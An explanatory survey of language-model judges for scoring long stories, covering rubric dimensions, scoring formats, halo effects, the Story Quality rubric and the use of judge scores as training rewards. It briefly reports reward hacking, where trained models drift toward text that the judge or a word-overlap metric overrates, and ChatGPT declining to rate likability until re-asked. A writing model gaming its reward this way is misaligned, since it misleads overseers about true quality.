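# Scoring long-form stories with language-model judges: rubrics, integer scales and their use as training rewards

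## How a language model gives a story a score

Researchers use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" when a large language model, a program that writes text in reply to written instructions, evaluates a text written by a person or another model. The judge needs no special training, only a prompt containing the text and instructions on what to assess. For fiction, it usually gives whole-number marks for qualities such as coherence or the believability of the characters. Researchers can average these marks over many stories to compare how well different models write fiction. They can also use the marks for each story to train a model to write.

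### One story and its seven marks

In *Narrative Studio*, Ghaffari and Hokamp (2025) describe a browser tool that extends a story opening one event at a time. They had a judge score the results to find out which way of extending an opening gave the best stories. One opening comes from Oscar Wilde's tale of a student who needs a red rose so that a girl will dance with him, and a nightingale who overhears his complaint. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4o family continued the tale until it had ten short passages. The nightingale vows to sing a rose into bloom, meets a guardian of the garden, flies into a storm in search of a nectar called Moon-Dew, and falls into a mirrored lake.

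A stronger OpenAI model, o1, served as the judge. Its prompt first gives it the role of an expert story critic and sets a scale from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent). Some scores have short descriptions, called anchors, such as "okay but flawed or somewhat boring" for a 5. The full text of the story comes next, followed by seven categories to rate. A rubric is a fixed set of written instructions that names the qualities and explains how to score them, and each quality with its own score is a dimension. The right-hand column below lists things in the nightingale story that a careful reader might weigh under each dimension.

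| Dimension | What the judge has to consider | In the nightingale story |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | Is the story engaging, structured and fluid? | The quest starts clearly; the prose grows hard to follow |
| Major flaws (a high mark means few) | Inconsistencies, repetitions, unnatural phrasing | Phrases such as "adjoining her song pulse harbor-sync" |
| Character behaviour | Are actions and dialogue consistent and believable? | The Nightingale hesitates and presses on, several times over |
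| Common sense | Do events fit general knowledge and logic? | The judge must decide how far magic excuses a fairy tale |
| Consistency | Does the story contradict itself? | She flies off in the fourth passage and is still hesitating in the fifth |
| Relatedness | Do the passages connect? | The Student drops out after the second passage, the Moon-Dew after the fourth |
| Cause and time | Do causes and the order of events make sense? | "Therefore" appears often, sometimes with little before it to justify it |

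The judge replies with seven integer scores and a short paragraph of comments in a machine-readable format. The prompt includes an example reply with scores of 8, 7, 9, 8, 9, 7 and 8. These can be combined into a single number by adding them (56 out of 70) or averaging them (8). This step is called aggregation, and the choice of rule can change which story wins. Ghaffari and Hokamp averaged each dimension separately over twenty stories and did not compute a total.

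A language model writes from left to right, so the comments, which come last in the reply, cannot have shaped the marks, although a model like o1 does reason privately before it answers. Other judges have to justify each mark. In *Steering Readerly Dynamics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rates story continuations from 1 to 5 on six dimensions and gives one sentence of evidence from the text for each.

The search method that produced the nightingale story averaged 7.56 for overall quality and 7.13 for freedom from major flaws, compared with 5.95 and 4.65 for the best of the simpler methods. A 7 for freedom from flaws seems too high if much of the prose resembled the "harbor-sync" passage, but one story is not enough evidence to judge, and Ghaffari and Hokamp left the comparison with human readers to future work.

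### Why counting matching words fails

Before language models could score stories, researchers mostly used formulas such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and short phrases that a machine's text shares with a human-written reference. *StoryER* (2022) points out that these formulas reward surface resemblance and penalise paraphrase. In an example from *OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), "he hired an attorney" and "he employed a lawyer" score only 0.40 out of 1 for single-word overlap, although they mean the same thing. Sentences with opposite meanings can overlap more, as "she agreed to get vaccinated" and "she disagreed to get vaccinated" do by sharing four of their five words.

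Many good stories fit the same prompt, and they may have almost nothing in common with the few references available. Guan and Huang (2020), in *UNION*, call this the one-to-many issue, and better word matching would not solve it. A good continuation of the nightingale's tale, for example, need not resemble Wilde's. In line with this, *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024), a survey of the field, reports very low correlation between these formulas' scores and human ratings of stories.

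Guan, Zhang and colleagues also tested newer automatic measures, including some that use no reference text. They damaged each of a set of human-written stories in one way, for example by reversing two events or replacing a word with its opposite. Most measures detected repetition and stray words but missed contradictions and scrambled time order. Five of the seven dimensions in Narrative Studio closely match the kinds of damage used in this test, so the rubric mostly checks for defects. Only its first dimension deals with whether anyone would enjoy the story.

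### The first comparison with human readers

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) asked language models and three certified English teachers the same questions about stories. For each of 200 writing prompts from a Reddit forum, they used one story by a forum member and one by GPT-2, an early and weak language model, and cut every story to under 150 words. The teachers and models rated the 400 fragments from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesiveness, likability and relevance to the prompt.

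The teachers preferred the human stories on all four questions. So did the two strongest models, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, while two weaker ones, T0 and text-curie-001, showed no clear preference. Rewording the instructions moved text-davinci-003's averages by up to about a quarter of a point and never reversed the order. Each teacher cost $140 per 200 stories; the model cost less than $5. (ChatGPT sometimes declined to rate likability on the ground that it could not experience enjoyment, and Chiang and Lee asked again until it gave a number.)

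The model and the teachers agreed much less than the headline result suggests. On likability, the teachers rated the two groups of stories more than a point apart, at 3.78 and 2.59, while text-davinci-003 rated them 3.99 and 3.84. For individual stories, its likability ratings correlated with the teachers' at about 0.2 by Kendall's tau, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about 60% of story pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. But the teachers hardly agreed with one another about likability either.

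### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores remain when the run, the judge or the wording of the prompt changes. Chiang and Lee tested the simplest form, consistency across runs, by sampling three answers to every question. For the human-written stories, text-davinci-003 gave the same likability score all three times in 68.5% of cases, and T0 did so in 7%.

Validity is how closely scores track the quality they are meant to measure. If teachers mark essays by counting pages, they will all give the same marks every time, but those marks will have little to do with the quality of the writing. Researchers usually check the validity of story scores by comparing them with human readers' judgments.

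The weak model text-curie-001 shows that a judge can score consistently without telling better stories from worse. On cohesiveness, it repeated its score exactly for 47.5% of the human-written stories, compared with 39.5% for text-davinci-003. Yet it gave the human and GPT-2 stories the same average, 2.82. A judge that gives nearly every story a 3 will often repeat its scores but is of no use, so researchers prefer statistics that discount this sort of agreement, such as the intraclass correlation.

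### Scoring one story or comparing two

Narrative Studio's judge uses direct scoring, which means it reads one story and gives it numbers. In pairwise comparison, a judge reads two stories and picks the better one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists both methods, along with ranking more than two texts at once.

Pairwise comparison helps when stories are close in quality, because two different stories can easily get the same whole-number score, whereas a judge that has to choose between them will usually pick one. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (Yang and Jin, 2025) notes that comparisons also often give steadier results, but cost more. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), however, direct scoring tended to match human judgements better, though on social-science texts rather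 than fiction. Comparisons can also depend on the order in which the texts are shown. When Chen, Dong and colleagues swapped the order of two pieces of creative writing, Kimi-K2.6 picked the piece in the same position both times, and so reversed its verdict, in 10.6% of pairs, while GPT-4o-mini did so in 78.7%.

Direct scoring requires the judge to read far less text than full pairwise comparison. Scoring five stories of 4,000 words each takes five calls to the judge and 20,000 words of reading. The same stories form ten pairs, and a careful tester runs each pair in both orders, so full pairwise comparison takes twenty calls with two stories in each, or 160,000 words, eight times as much. Comparing only some of the pairs reduces that total. Direct scoring is also convenient for training because each story gets its own number without waiting for the rest, and separate scores for each dimension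 show which quality rose or fell.

### What length changes

A judge that handles a paragraph well may do badly on a story of several thousand words, partly because the number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the length. A 150-word fragment has perhaps ten sentences, which form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, while a 4,500-word story has about 300 sentences and nearly 45,000 such pairs. The judge must also assess whether the pace holds and whether the ending resolves what the opening set up, which it can't do from any single passage.

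The measured effect of story length varies between studies. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tested whether models notice continuity errors, and all the models did slightly worse on longer stories (correlations between −0.1 and −0.2). Chen, Dong and colleagues found no decline with length on creative writing, but their judges were weak at every length, agreeing with human preferences on about 58% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The researchers conclude that the subjectivity of the task matters as well as word count.

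These problems are clearer at the length of a novel. Yang and Jin compared models' scores with readers' average ratings on the review site Goodreads. When GPT-4o read a whole book in one pass, the correlation was 0.055, which is close to zero. When it scored each chapter and the researchers averaged the results, the correlation was 0.152, which is still low. These were models from 2024, and newer ones read long texts better, but Wan and Chen (2026) report a related failure in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*. A judge that must list every contradiction in a very long story leaves many out. The number it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% as stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about as much again up to 100,000, although the writing had not improved. To address this, they had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions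 that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words.

### Ranking stories and training on the scores

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model being trained is called the policy, and the score given to each attempt is called the reward. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a small story-writing model this way. The policy wrote five stories for each writing prompt, and a judge scored them. A method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then made the policy more likely to write like the higher-scoring stories and less likely to write like the lower-scoring ones.

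A judge's score can serve as a measurement or as a training reward without any change to the judge. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and evaluation metrics are largely the same tool, used by two research communities that rarely read each other's work. Researchers also turned older word-overlap formulas from measurements into rewards, and the models trained on them learned to produce text that scored highly but did not read fluently.

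A judge that ranks story-writing models well may not score individual stories well enough for training. To rank two models, a researcher averages over many stories, which cancels much of the judge's random error. Training depends on differences between stories written for the same prompt, which may be small. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four chatbot answers each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 across all answers, which many teams would accept, but at 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect picking would have achieved. Much of the overall agreement came from prompts whose answers were all good or all poor, which doesn't help in choosing among them. The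 study used no fiction and involved no training, so the figures may not carry over to stories, but story scores also vary both between prompts and between answers to the same prompt.

Training also changes what the judge has to read, because the model being trained shifts towards whatever earns high marks, including writing that the judge overrates by mistake. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues considered existing writing benchmarks unsuitable as a reward because they were built mainly to rank models and had few anchors and descriptions with little detail. They wrote a more detailed rubric but did not train a second model on an older rubric for comparison. This leaves open how much better a judge has to be before its marks are fit to train on, and whether a more detailed rubric is enough.

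## What coherence, characterisation and readability mean

Coherence, characterisation and readability each cover several qualities, and a story can have some of them without the others, so two researchers who both report a coherence score may have measured different things. Narrative Studio's rubric has separate dimensions for consistency, for how passages connect, and for cause and time, while many other rubrics put all three under "coherence". Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier work on story generation in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* and found no agreed set of criteria. Some criteria were the same quality under different names, and others, such as grammar, were not specific to stories.

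### Coherence

A coherent story makes sense from one line to the next and as a whole. Local logic means that each sentence or event fits its neighbours, so a man who has just locked himself out can't be sitting at his kitchen table in the next line. Continuity means that facts hold across distant scenes, so a heroine who is an only child in the first chapter can't phone her sister in the ninth. Causal shape means that earlier events cause later ones and lead to the ending. A series of plausible episodes that could be reordered without a reader noticing has local logic and continuity but no causal shape.

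Researchers often ask raters about only part of coherence. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) asked how well a story's sentences fit together, which is mostly local logic, and asked separately whether the story obeyed common sense. COHESENTIA, a dataset covered in *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?*, has coherence scores both sentence by sentence and for the whole text. A story can lose coherence as a whole even when its sentences are fine. Xie and colleagues cut some human stories to their first ten sentences, and crowd workers rated these 4.22 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.67 for stories by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The researchers suspect that the missing endings lowered the human stories' scores.

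Checking continuity takes more than finding two statements that can't both be true, because characters can be wrong. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), which describes a memory system for story-writing models, gives the example of Leo, who leaves a key in a drawer. While he is away, Mara moves it into a hollow book. Leo's belief that the key is still in the drawer is false, but it isn't a continuity error. It would be an error if he came home and went straight to the book. The system therefore stores facts about the world separately from each character's beliefs, and it records when each fact was true.

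An unreliable narrator is a harder version of the same problem. Suppose he says in chapter one that he never met the dead woman, and in chapter six he remembers dancing with her. A judge that treats both statements as facts about the story's world will report a contradiction, while one that treats them as the narrator's claims will report a lie, which may be the point of the book. The judge needs the rest of the text to decide between these readings. The contradiction is part of the story if another character catches him lying or he has a reason to hide the dance, but it is probably the author's mistake if nothing else in the text accounts for it.

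In a non-linear plot, the order of telling differs from the order of events. A story can open with a man's funeral and then show him ordering breakfast, as long as the breakfast happened before he died. To score continuity and cause, the judge has to rebuild the timeline and check the events against it. A timeline that is consistent but too well hidden for any reader to work out is better counted against readability than against coherence.

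### Characterisation

Characterisation is how well a story creates its characters. A character is consistent if her actions fit what the reader knows about her, or if the story explains why she has changed. She has depth if the reader can infer wants, doubts and conflicts beyond those the plot needs. It also matters whether her choices drive events. A rough test is whether the plot would have to change if she had a different temperament.

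A character can be consistent and important to the plot without having any depth. In Aesop's fable, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. He behaves consistently and the plot depends on his decision, but he has one trait and no history. A rubric that always rewards depth would give him a low score, although adding a history would make the fable worse. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) similarly notes that whether more complexity is desirable depends on the audience. On dimensions like these, a higher score describes the story but doesn't necessarily mean that it is better.

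### Readability

Readability covers whether the prose is mechanically correct, how easy it is to read, and whether it is enjoyable. These qualities don't always occur together. An instruction manual can be correct and easy to read without being enjoyable, and some very good novels are hard to read.

Raters in a study by Xie and colleagues agreed less about how grammatically correct each story was than about how coherent it was, though grammar ought to be more objective. For stories based on Reddit prompts, one rater's marks correlated with the average of the other two at 0.51 for grammar and 0.70 for coherence. Some raters were much stricter about grammar than others.

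Readability formulas measure something narrower than a judge does. A well-known one, Flesch reading ease, uses only the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher scores mean easier text. "She waited all week, and it rained, and no letter came" has eleven words and thirteen syllables and scores about 96, which is very easy. "Came letter no and rained it and week all waited she" gets the same score because the formula doesn't use word order. The formula takes very little computation and always gives the same text the same score, so it can help an editor spot text that is too hard for young children. It can't detect bad grammar or dull prose. A language-model judge can try to detect both, though its scores may vary from run to run.

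Deliberate sentence fragments break the rules of mechanics. The model that Rajendhran and colleagues trained wrote a story in which a hacker on a first date thinks in lines such as "Zero packet loss. Connection stable." A judge that counts grammatical errors would penalise both fragments, but they suit the narrator. A better test is whether the fragments are part of a voice that the story keeps up or appear at random. One human rater thought the story had slightly too much jargon, "but to good effect", and also complained of "logical incoherence throughout the story". The model judge gave it 15 out of 20 for coherence.

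Clear prose can also lack substance. In Xie and colleagues' study, crowd workers gave five-sentence stories by BART, an older and much smaller model, 3.92 for grammar and 2.60 for enjoyment. An empty story deserves high marks for mechanics and readability, so the rubric also needs a dimension such as enjoyment, depth or interest on which it can score low. Otherwise, the story can rank near the top.

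Enjoyment and coherence can even move in opposite directions. For news stories, the crowd workers rated GPT-3 above human journalists for coherence (4.52 against 4.10) but below them for enjoyment (3.20 against 3.72). A second group of raters, who read different stories, did not reproduce the enjoyment result. *Steering Readerly Dynamics* trained models on human stories to reproduce how suspense or humour rises and falls. In some settings this brought the pattern closer to human writing, but coherence dropped by as much as 30%.

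### How three rubrics divide the ground

Chhun, Colombo and colleagues drew on social-science research about good stories to choose six dimensions, and used them to build a dataset called HANNA. It has 1,056 short stories, with one by a person and ten by different computer systems for each of 96 prompts. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 on every dimension. The model judge in *Steering Readerly Dynamics* still scores all six.

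EQ-Bench Longform is a benchmark in which a model judge scores long stories. Rajendhran and colleagues list twelve dimensions for it, six of which are faults. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* reports sixteen criteria for the same benchmark, so "Longform" scores from different papers may not measure the same things.

The third rubric adapts the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, a psychological test, to fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues (2023) wrote it as fourteen yes-or-no questions under Torrance's four headings: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. The table sorts the dimensions of all three rubrics by the qualities defined above, though some could go in more than one row.

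| | HANNA | EQ-Bench Longform | Torrance-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Coherence | Coherent; Compelling Plot | Coherence; pacing; ending; turns that surprise and still fit |
| Characterisation | Empathy | Nuanced Characters; Weak Dialogue | Character development; range of perspectives; balance of inner and outer life |
| Readability | (none) | Amateurish; Purple Prose; Forced Poetry or Metaphor; Tell-Don't-Show | Literary language; balance of scene and summary |
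| Other | Relevance; Surprise; Engagement; Complexity | Faithful to Writing Prompt; Emotionally Engaging; Well-earned Lightness or Darkness; Unsurprising or Uncreative | Originality of theme, of thought and of form; setting; subtext |

HANNA has no dimension for prose and covers character indirectly, through empathy. Empathy is supposed to measure how well the reader understood the characters' emotions, but a 5 requires that at least one character "completely involved you on an emotional level". A reader can understand a cold murderer perfectly without feeling involved, and the rubric doesn't make clear what mark to give in that case. *OpeNLGauge* avoids this problem by defining empathy for a model judge as how clearly and deeply the story conveys emotion. This is a property of the text, which makes more sense for a judge that may not feel anything.

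HANNA's raters also judged characters as part of complexity, where "realistic characters" is one of five features that earn a higher mark. Surprise overlaps with coherence. The lowest mark for surprise goes to endings that were obvious from the start or make no sense, and a 5 goes to an ending that surprises the reader but had enough clues to be predictable. Removing the clues therefore lowers the surprise score, even if it makes the ending more surprising.

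The Torrance-based test handles the fox better than a dimension such as "Nuanced Characters" would, because it checks whether each character has the right level of complexity for the story. According to the summary in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel, 2024), Chakrabarty and colleagues found that model-written stories passed fewer of the tests than human-written ones, and that model judges' answers did not correlate positively with those of human assessors.

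### The halo effect

The halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression of a story influences the marks on every dimension. A rater who loves the prose gives the story a high mark for coherence too, without checking the plot. The HANNA researchers seem to have expected this. They told raters that a story's failure to match its prompt should affect only the relevance mark, and added, "Do not rate 1 everywhere, or we will reject!"

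In one HANNA prompt, a dead exterminator fights every creature he ever killed. One rater gave the human-written story 5 for relevance, 5 for coherence, 1 for empathy, 3 for surprise, 4 for engagement and 1 for complexity. Another gave it 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3, in the same order. The second rater's scores might reflect a halo effect, where an overall impression shapes every score, or the rater might have found the story weak on every dimension. It takes many stories to tell which. If the scores for two dimensions rise and fall together far more than the qualities themselves do, an overall impression is probably influencing both.

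Chhun and colleagues calculated these correlations for the ten machine-written stories under each prompt, then averaged them over the prompts. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.16 between relevance and surprise to 0.62 between coherence and engagement, with a mean of about 0.41. Ignoring ties, the coherence and engagement marks put about 81% of story pairs in the same order, compared with 58% for relevance and surprise. Chhun and colleagues take the moderate correlations as evidence that the six dimensions measure different things.

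A high correlation can have causes other than a halo. People may enjoy a story more because it makes sense, and overlapping definitions also push marks together. But a rough calculation suggests that raters' errors on coherence and engagement were also correlated, so that a rater who overrated a story's coherence tended to overrate its engagement. If the errors were independent, the correlation between the marks should not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (the share of variation that comes from real differences between stories), was only 0.29 for coherence and 0.46 for engagement. This gives a ceiling of √(0.29 × 0.46), or about 0.37, but the observed correlation was 0.62. A halo could explain the correlated errors, but so could a few raters who are generous about everything. The comparison is also loose, because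 the reliabilities have wide margins of error and cover all prompts at once, while the correlation compares stories within a prompt.

Chhun and colleagues found higher correlations between the dimensions when they first averaged the marks for each system, because a good system tended to be better at everything. One overall mark might therefore rank writing models nearly as well as six separate marks. Stories written for the same prompt more often do well on one dimension and badly on another. If a judge's overall impression of a story influences all of its marks (a halo effect), the marks hide differences that the policy could have learned from in training.

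Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel had small language models rate the HANNA stories on one dimension per call. The table compares the average marks from one of these models, Beluga-13B, with those from the human raters. HINT was the weakest of the ten story-writing systems.

| Stories by | Rated by | Relevance | Coherence | Empathy | Surprise | Engagement | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 4.17 | 4.43 | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.88 | 3.73 |
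| People | Beluga-13B | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.42 | 3.11 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| GPT-2 | People | 2.81 | 3.29 | 2.47 | 2.21 | 2.86 | 2.68 |
| GPT-2 | Beluga-13B | 2.57 | 2.36 | 2.72 | 2.59 | 2.67 | 2.89 |
| HINT | People | 2.29 | 2.38 | 1.74 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| HINT | Beluga-13B | 1.57 | 1.31 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.43 |

Across the six dimensions, the human raters' highest and lowest average scores for the human stories are 1.28 points apart, while Beluga-13B's are 0.47 apart. Beluga-13B's gap is similarly narrow for the other two sets of stories. People rated even HINT's stories higher for coherence than for complexity or surprise, whereas Beluga-13B gave coherence the lowest score of the six. This suggests that the name of the dimension affected the model's scores less than people's, but it is weaker evidence than a correlation because averages don't show how the scores for individual stories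 varied together.

Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel suggest a reason that they did not test: the models may grade vocabulary, syntax and grammar whatever dimension the prompt names. Beluga-13B's explanations differed by dimension, using words like "twist" and "predictable" for surprise. But when human checkers reviewed a sample of 100 explanations, they found that 31% made claims the story didn't support. A judge can apparently write a comment that suits the dimension but give a score based on a general impression. These were small models from 2023, and current judges may separate the dimensions better.

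### One call or several

A judge can score every dimension in one call, as in Narrative Studio, or score each in a separate call. In a joint call, the judge writes its marks in sequence, so an 8 for overall quality may move the later coherence mark closer to 8. Separate calls remove this influence but not the halo effect, because the judge still reads the whole story every time and can form the same overall impression. Beluga-13B's marks were close together even though it never saw its earlier answers.

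A judge that scores all dimensions in one call sees every definition, so it can assign a fault to the dimension where it belongs instead of deducting marks for the same plot hole under coherence, plot and engagement. Rajendhran and colleagues gave their judge a rubric with sixteen main dimensions and rules against overlap. Separate calls also require much more reading when stories are long. To score a 4,000-word story on twelve dimensions, the judge reads 4,000 words in one call or 48,000 in twelve, and during training it has to do this for every rollout.

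A researcher can test for a halo more directly by damaging one quality of a story and leaving the others alone. For example, if a story establishes that a character is an only child, giving her a sister in chapter nine should lower the mark for coherence but not the mark for readability. If both marks fall, the judge is not scoring the two qualities separately. Scoring the same damaged stories with one call for all qualities, and then with a separate call for each, would show whether separate calls reduce the halo enough to justify the extra calls.

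## Writing the rubric: anchors, evidence and totals

EQ-Bench Longform has its judge mark a story from 0 to 20 for qualities such as "Nuanced Characters" and "Purple Prose", but doesn't describe what earns a 5 or a 15. One judge might give 12 for coherence to a story with a single slip, while another might give 12 to one that barely holds together. Rajendhran and colleagues wanted more precise definitions because they were going to train a model on the marks. Their rubric, Story Quality, runs to several pages, mostly rules about when to give or withhold points.

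### Points earned and points lost

A story can earn up to 100 points on six dimensions and lose up to 151 on ten others.

| Earns points for | Up to | Loses points for | Up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilling the prompt | 15 | Breaking the prompt's explicit rules | 15 |
| Narrative arc, pacing and ending | 20 | Incoherence, continuity errors, confused point of view | 20 |
| Character depth and agency | 15 | Generic or templated language | 15 |
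| Distinctive voice | 15 | Too much summary, thin sensory detail | 15 |
| Concrete scenes and settings | 20 | Over-explaining and repetition | 15 |
| Theme, emotion and subtext | 15 | Drift, bloat and structural breakdown | 20 |
| | | Dialogue problems | 15 |
| | | Mechanical and formatting errors | 8 |
| | | Predictability and cliché | 8 |
| | | Overwrought or meaningless language | 20 |

A bonus and an extra penalty, each worth up to 8 points, cover merits and faults that the sixteen dimensions don't. The total is the points earned minus the points lost, plus the bonus, minus the extra penalty, so it can range from −159 to 108. A story with 14 points or fewer is rated "very poor" and one with 55 to 74 is rated "good". The maximum for each dimension is also its weight, so the worst possible spelling loses a story less than half as many points as the worst possible incoherence.

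The six positive dimensions describe what a story achieves as a whole, and the ten penalties cover faults a reader could point to in a particular sentence or section. A dull but tidy story might earn 50 points and lose 10, while an ambitious but messy one might earn 85 and lose 45. Both total 40, but they need opposite kinds of revision. During training the policy learns only from the total, so the split mainly helps the researchers see what is going right or wrong.

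In their main evaluation, the penalties separated strong models from weak ones more than the merits did. Stories by Qwen3.5-9B, the small model they later trained, earned an average of 63.4 points for merits and lost 45.0 to penalties. Stories by GPT-5.4, which was also the judge, earned 84.8 and lost 13.0. The totals differed by about 54 points, 32 of which came from the penalties.

### The rules for awarding points

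Each of the sixteen dimensions has four score bands, each with an anchor. The table paraphrases the anchors for character depth, where a high score is good, and for coherence, where a high score is bad.

| Character depth: points earned | What the characters are like | Coherence: points lost | What reading the story is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | They fill roles, with generic or convenient motives | 0–4 | It makes sense, with at most rare or slight confusion |
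| 5–8 | They have some individuality, but their choices cost them little or don't fit together | 5–10 | There are noticeable problems, but the reader can mostly work out what happened |
| 9–12 | They are recognisable people whose choices have believable reasons and consequences | 11–16 | The reader has to work to follow events |
| 13–15 | They are vivid and specific, and their decisions under pressure shape the story | 17–20 | The logic or point of view often collapses, and the reader is lost repeatedly |

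The anchors make scoring easier because the judge can first choose among four descriptions and then pick a number within the matching band. The second choice still involves some guesswork, since the rubric has no criteria for distinguishing a 6 for coherence from a 9.

The rubric also lists what each dimension does not measure and usually names the dimension that does. A middle section that drags lowers the mark for narrative arc, but the drift penalty applies only if the story loses focus, for instance by running well past its natural end. A stock phrase counts as generic language, a stock plot as predictability and a strained metaphor as overwrought language, though a reader might call all of them bad writing.

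These exclusions support a general rule against penalising the same fault under several headings. Suppose a murder victim answers the telephone in chapter five. Without the rule, a judge could deduct 6 points for continuity, 6 for structural breakdown and 4 for dialogue that no longer makes sense, a total of 16 points for one mistake. The penalty for a fault would depend on how many dimensions it affected, and the maximum for each dimension would no longer control its weight.

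The judge must also give evidence for every dimension. It writes one to three sentences of justification, copies one or two quotations of at most twelve words, and explains why the mark is not clearly higher or lower. It may leave out the quotation only when it deducts nothing. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel found that judges sometimes justify a mark with claims that the story doesn't support. Quotations make unsupported claims easier to catch because a program can search the story for the exact words, but the search can't determine whether those words are a fault. Some faults, such as a missing ending, also leave little to quote.

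Penalties depend more on how much damage a fault does than on how many faults there are. One severe error can use up most of a dimension's range, while several trivial ones may lower the score by a point or two. This is fairer to long stories, which have more room for small slips, but length still has some effect. Rajendhran and colleagues noticed that very short stories could get inflated scores because the judge had fewer sentences to find fault with, and they corrected for this in the reward formula.

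The judge also has to give the writer the benefit of the doubt before deducting points, so it doesn't deduct any for a sentence fragment that seems deliberate. But a high positive score requires evidence sustained across the story, and "competent but generic" work belongs in the low or middle bands. Together, these rules should stop a judge from nitpicking a bold story while giving high marks to a smooth one.

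The judge must not guess whether a person or a machine wrote the story, but it may note signs such as templated phrasing if it treats them as features of the text. Rajendhran and colleagues chose some of the penalties, including those for generic language and predictability, after comparing stories by language models with stories by people. A judge could therefore follow the rule and still favour human writing on average, which was one aim of the rubric.

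### The two catch-all terms

No list of dimensions can cover everything a story might do well or badly, so Rajendhran and colleagues include an open-ended bonus and an extra penalty in their rubric. The bonus could reward an object that gathers meaning as the story goes on, and the penalty could apply to jokes in a scene that needed dread. A judge can most easily reward a vague good impression through open-ended terms like these, so the rubric makes them hard to use. To award a bonus, the judge must name a specific effect at a specific moment, say which existing dimension comes closest to covering it, and explain why that dimension falls short. Praise such as "beautiful prose" must score 0, and any bonus of 2 or more also needs a quotation.

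Further limits apply after the judge has finished. The bonus is cancelled if the points lost exceed half the points earned. The extra penalty is capped at 3 if the points earned exceed one and a half times the points lost. Qwen3.5-9B earned 63.4 points and lost 45.0 on average, so at those scores a bonus would be cancelled and an extra penalty would apply in full. With GPT-5.4's scores, the bonus would count and the penalty would be capped.

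Near the bonus limit, a small change in penalties can cause a large change in the total. A story that earns 60 points, loses 30 and has a bonus of 8 totals 38, which is "fair". If the judge deducts one more point, the story loses its bonus and the total drops to 29, which is "poor". A judge's penalties can easily vary by one point, so some stories close to the limit will move by nine points for no good reason. This hardly matters in an average over hundreds of stories, but it could reverse the order of two stories written for the same prompt.

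### Scoring an invented passage

Story Quality is meant for complete stories, but a short passage is enough to show how the bands work:

> Ines had kept the lighthouse for nine years and had never learned to swim. On Thursday the supply boat hit the rocks with Tomas aboard, and the coastguard said forty minutes. She tied one end of the rope to the railing and the other round her waist, and left her boots on the step, side by side, so that somebody would know. She swam out to him in long, easy strokes.
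>
> "You took your time," said Tomas.
>
> "I was finishing my tea," said Ines.

For character depth, a 9 out of 15 seems reasonable. Ines makes a decision under pressure that drives the scene, and "left her boots on the step, side by side" suggests that she expects to drown. This is more than a stock rescuer would do, so the mark belongs above the 5–8 band. It shouldn't be much higher than 9, because the passage doesn't show what Tomas means to her or what she wants apart from saving him.

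The quotations "had never learned to swim" and "swam out to him in long, easy strokes" support the coherence penalty. This contradiction is a serious error because the danger of the rescue depends on the character being unable to swim. The reader can still follow what happened, so the penalty stays in the 5–10 band, and 7 is a fair choice. A judge that counted errors would find only one and might deduct 2 points. Describing the boots as black, then brown, then black again would add up to more errors but deserve a smaller penalty.

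The contradiction also affects Ines's character. If she can swim easily, her decision demands much less of her, and a second judge might lower the mark for character depth to 7. The rubric doesn't clearly forbid this, because the rule against double counting applies to the penalties, and the exclusions for character depth cover dialogue and general plot quality but not continuity. Both judges would have followed the rules, but the first judge's two marks add 2 points to the total (9 − 7) and the second judge's add nothing (7 − 7).

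If a later paragraph revealed that Ines had lied for years about being unable to swim, there should be no penalty, so the judge needs to read to the end before deducting anything.

### How much the anchors improved agreement

Rajendhran and colleagues compared three judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, on 100 stories by human writers and 100 by each of nine language models. The judges used two rubrics, one with only the dimension names from EQ-Bench Longform and an older version of Story Quality that already had anchors. Agreement between the judges, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.64 with the bare names and 0.81 with the anchored rubric. Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to disagree with the other two judges, which the researchers attribute to the ambiguity of the bare rubric.

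This comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the anchors. The rubrics also differed in the number and choice of dimensions, the points available for each, the use of separate penalties, and the rules on evidence and overlap, any of which could have brought the judges' scores closer together. A cleaner test would be to delete only the anchors from Story Quality and have the same judges score the same stories again.

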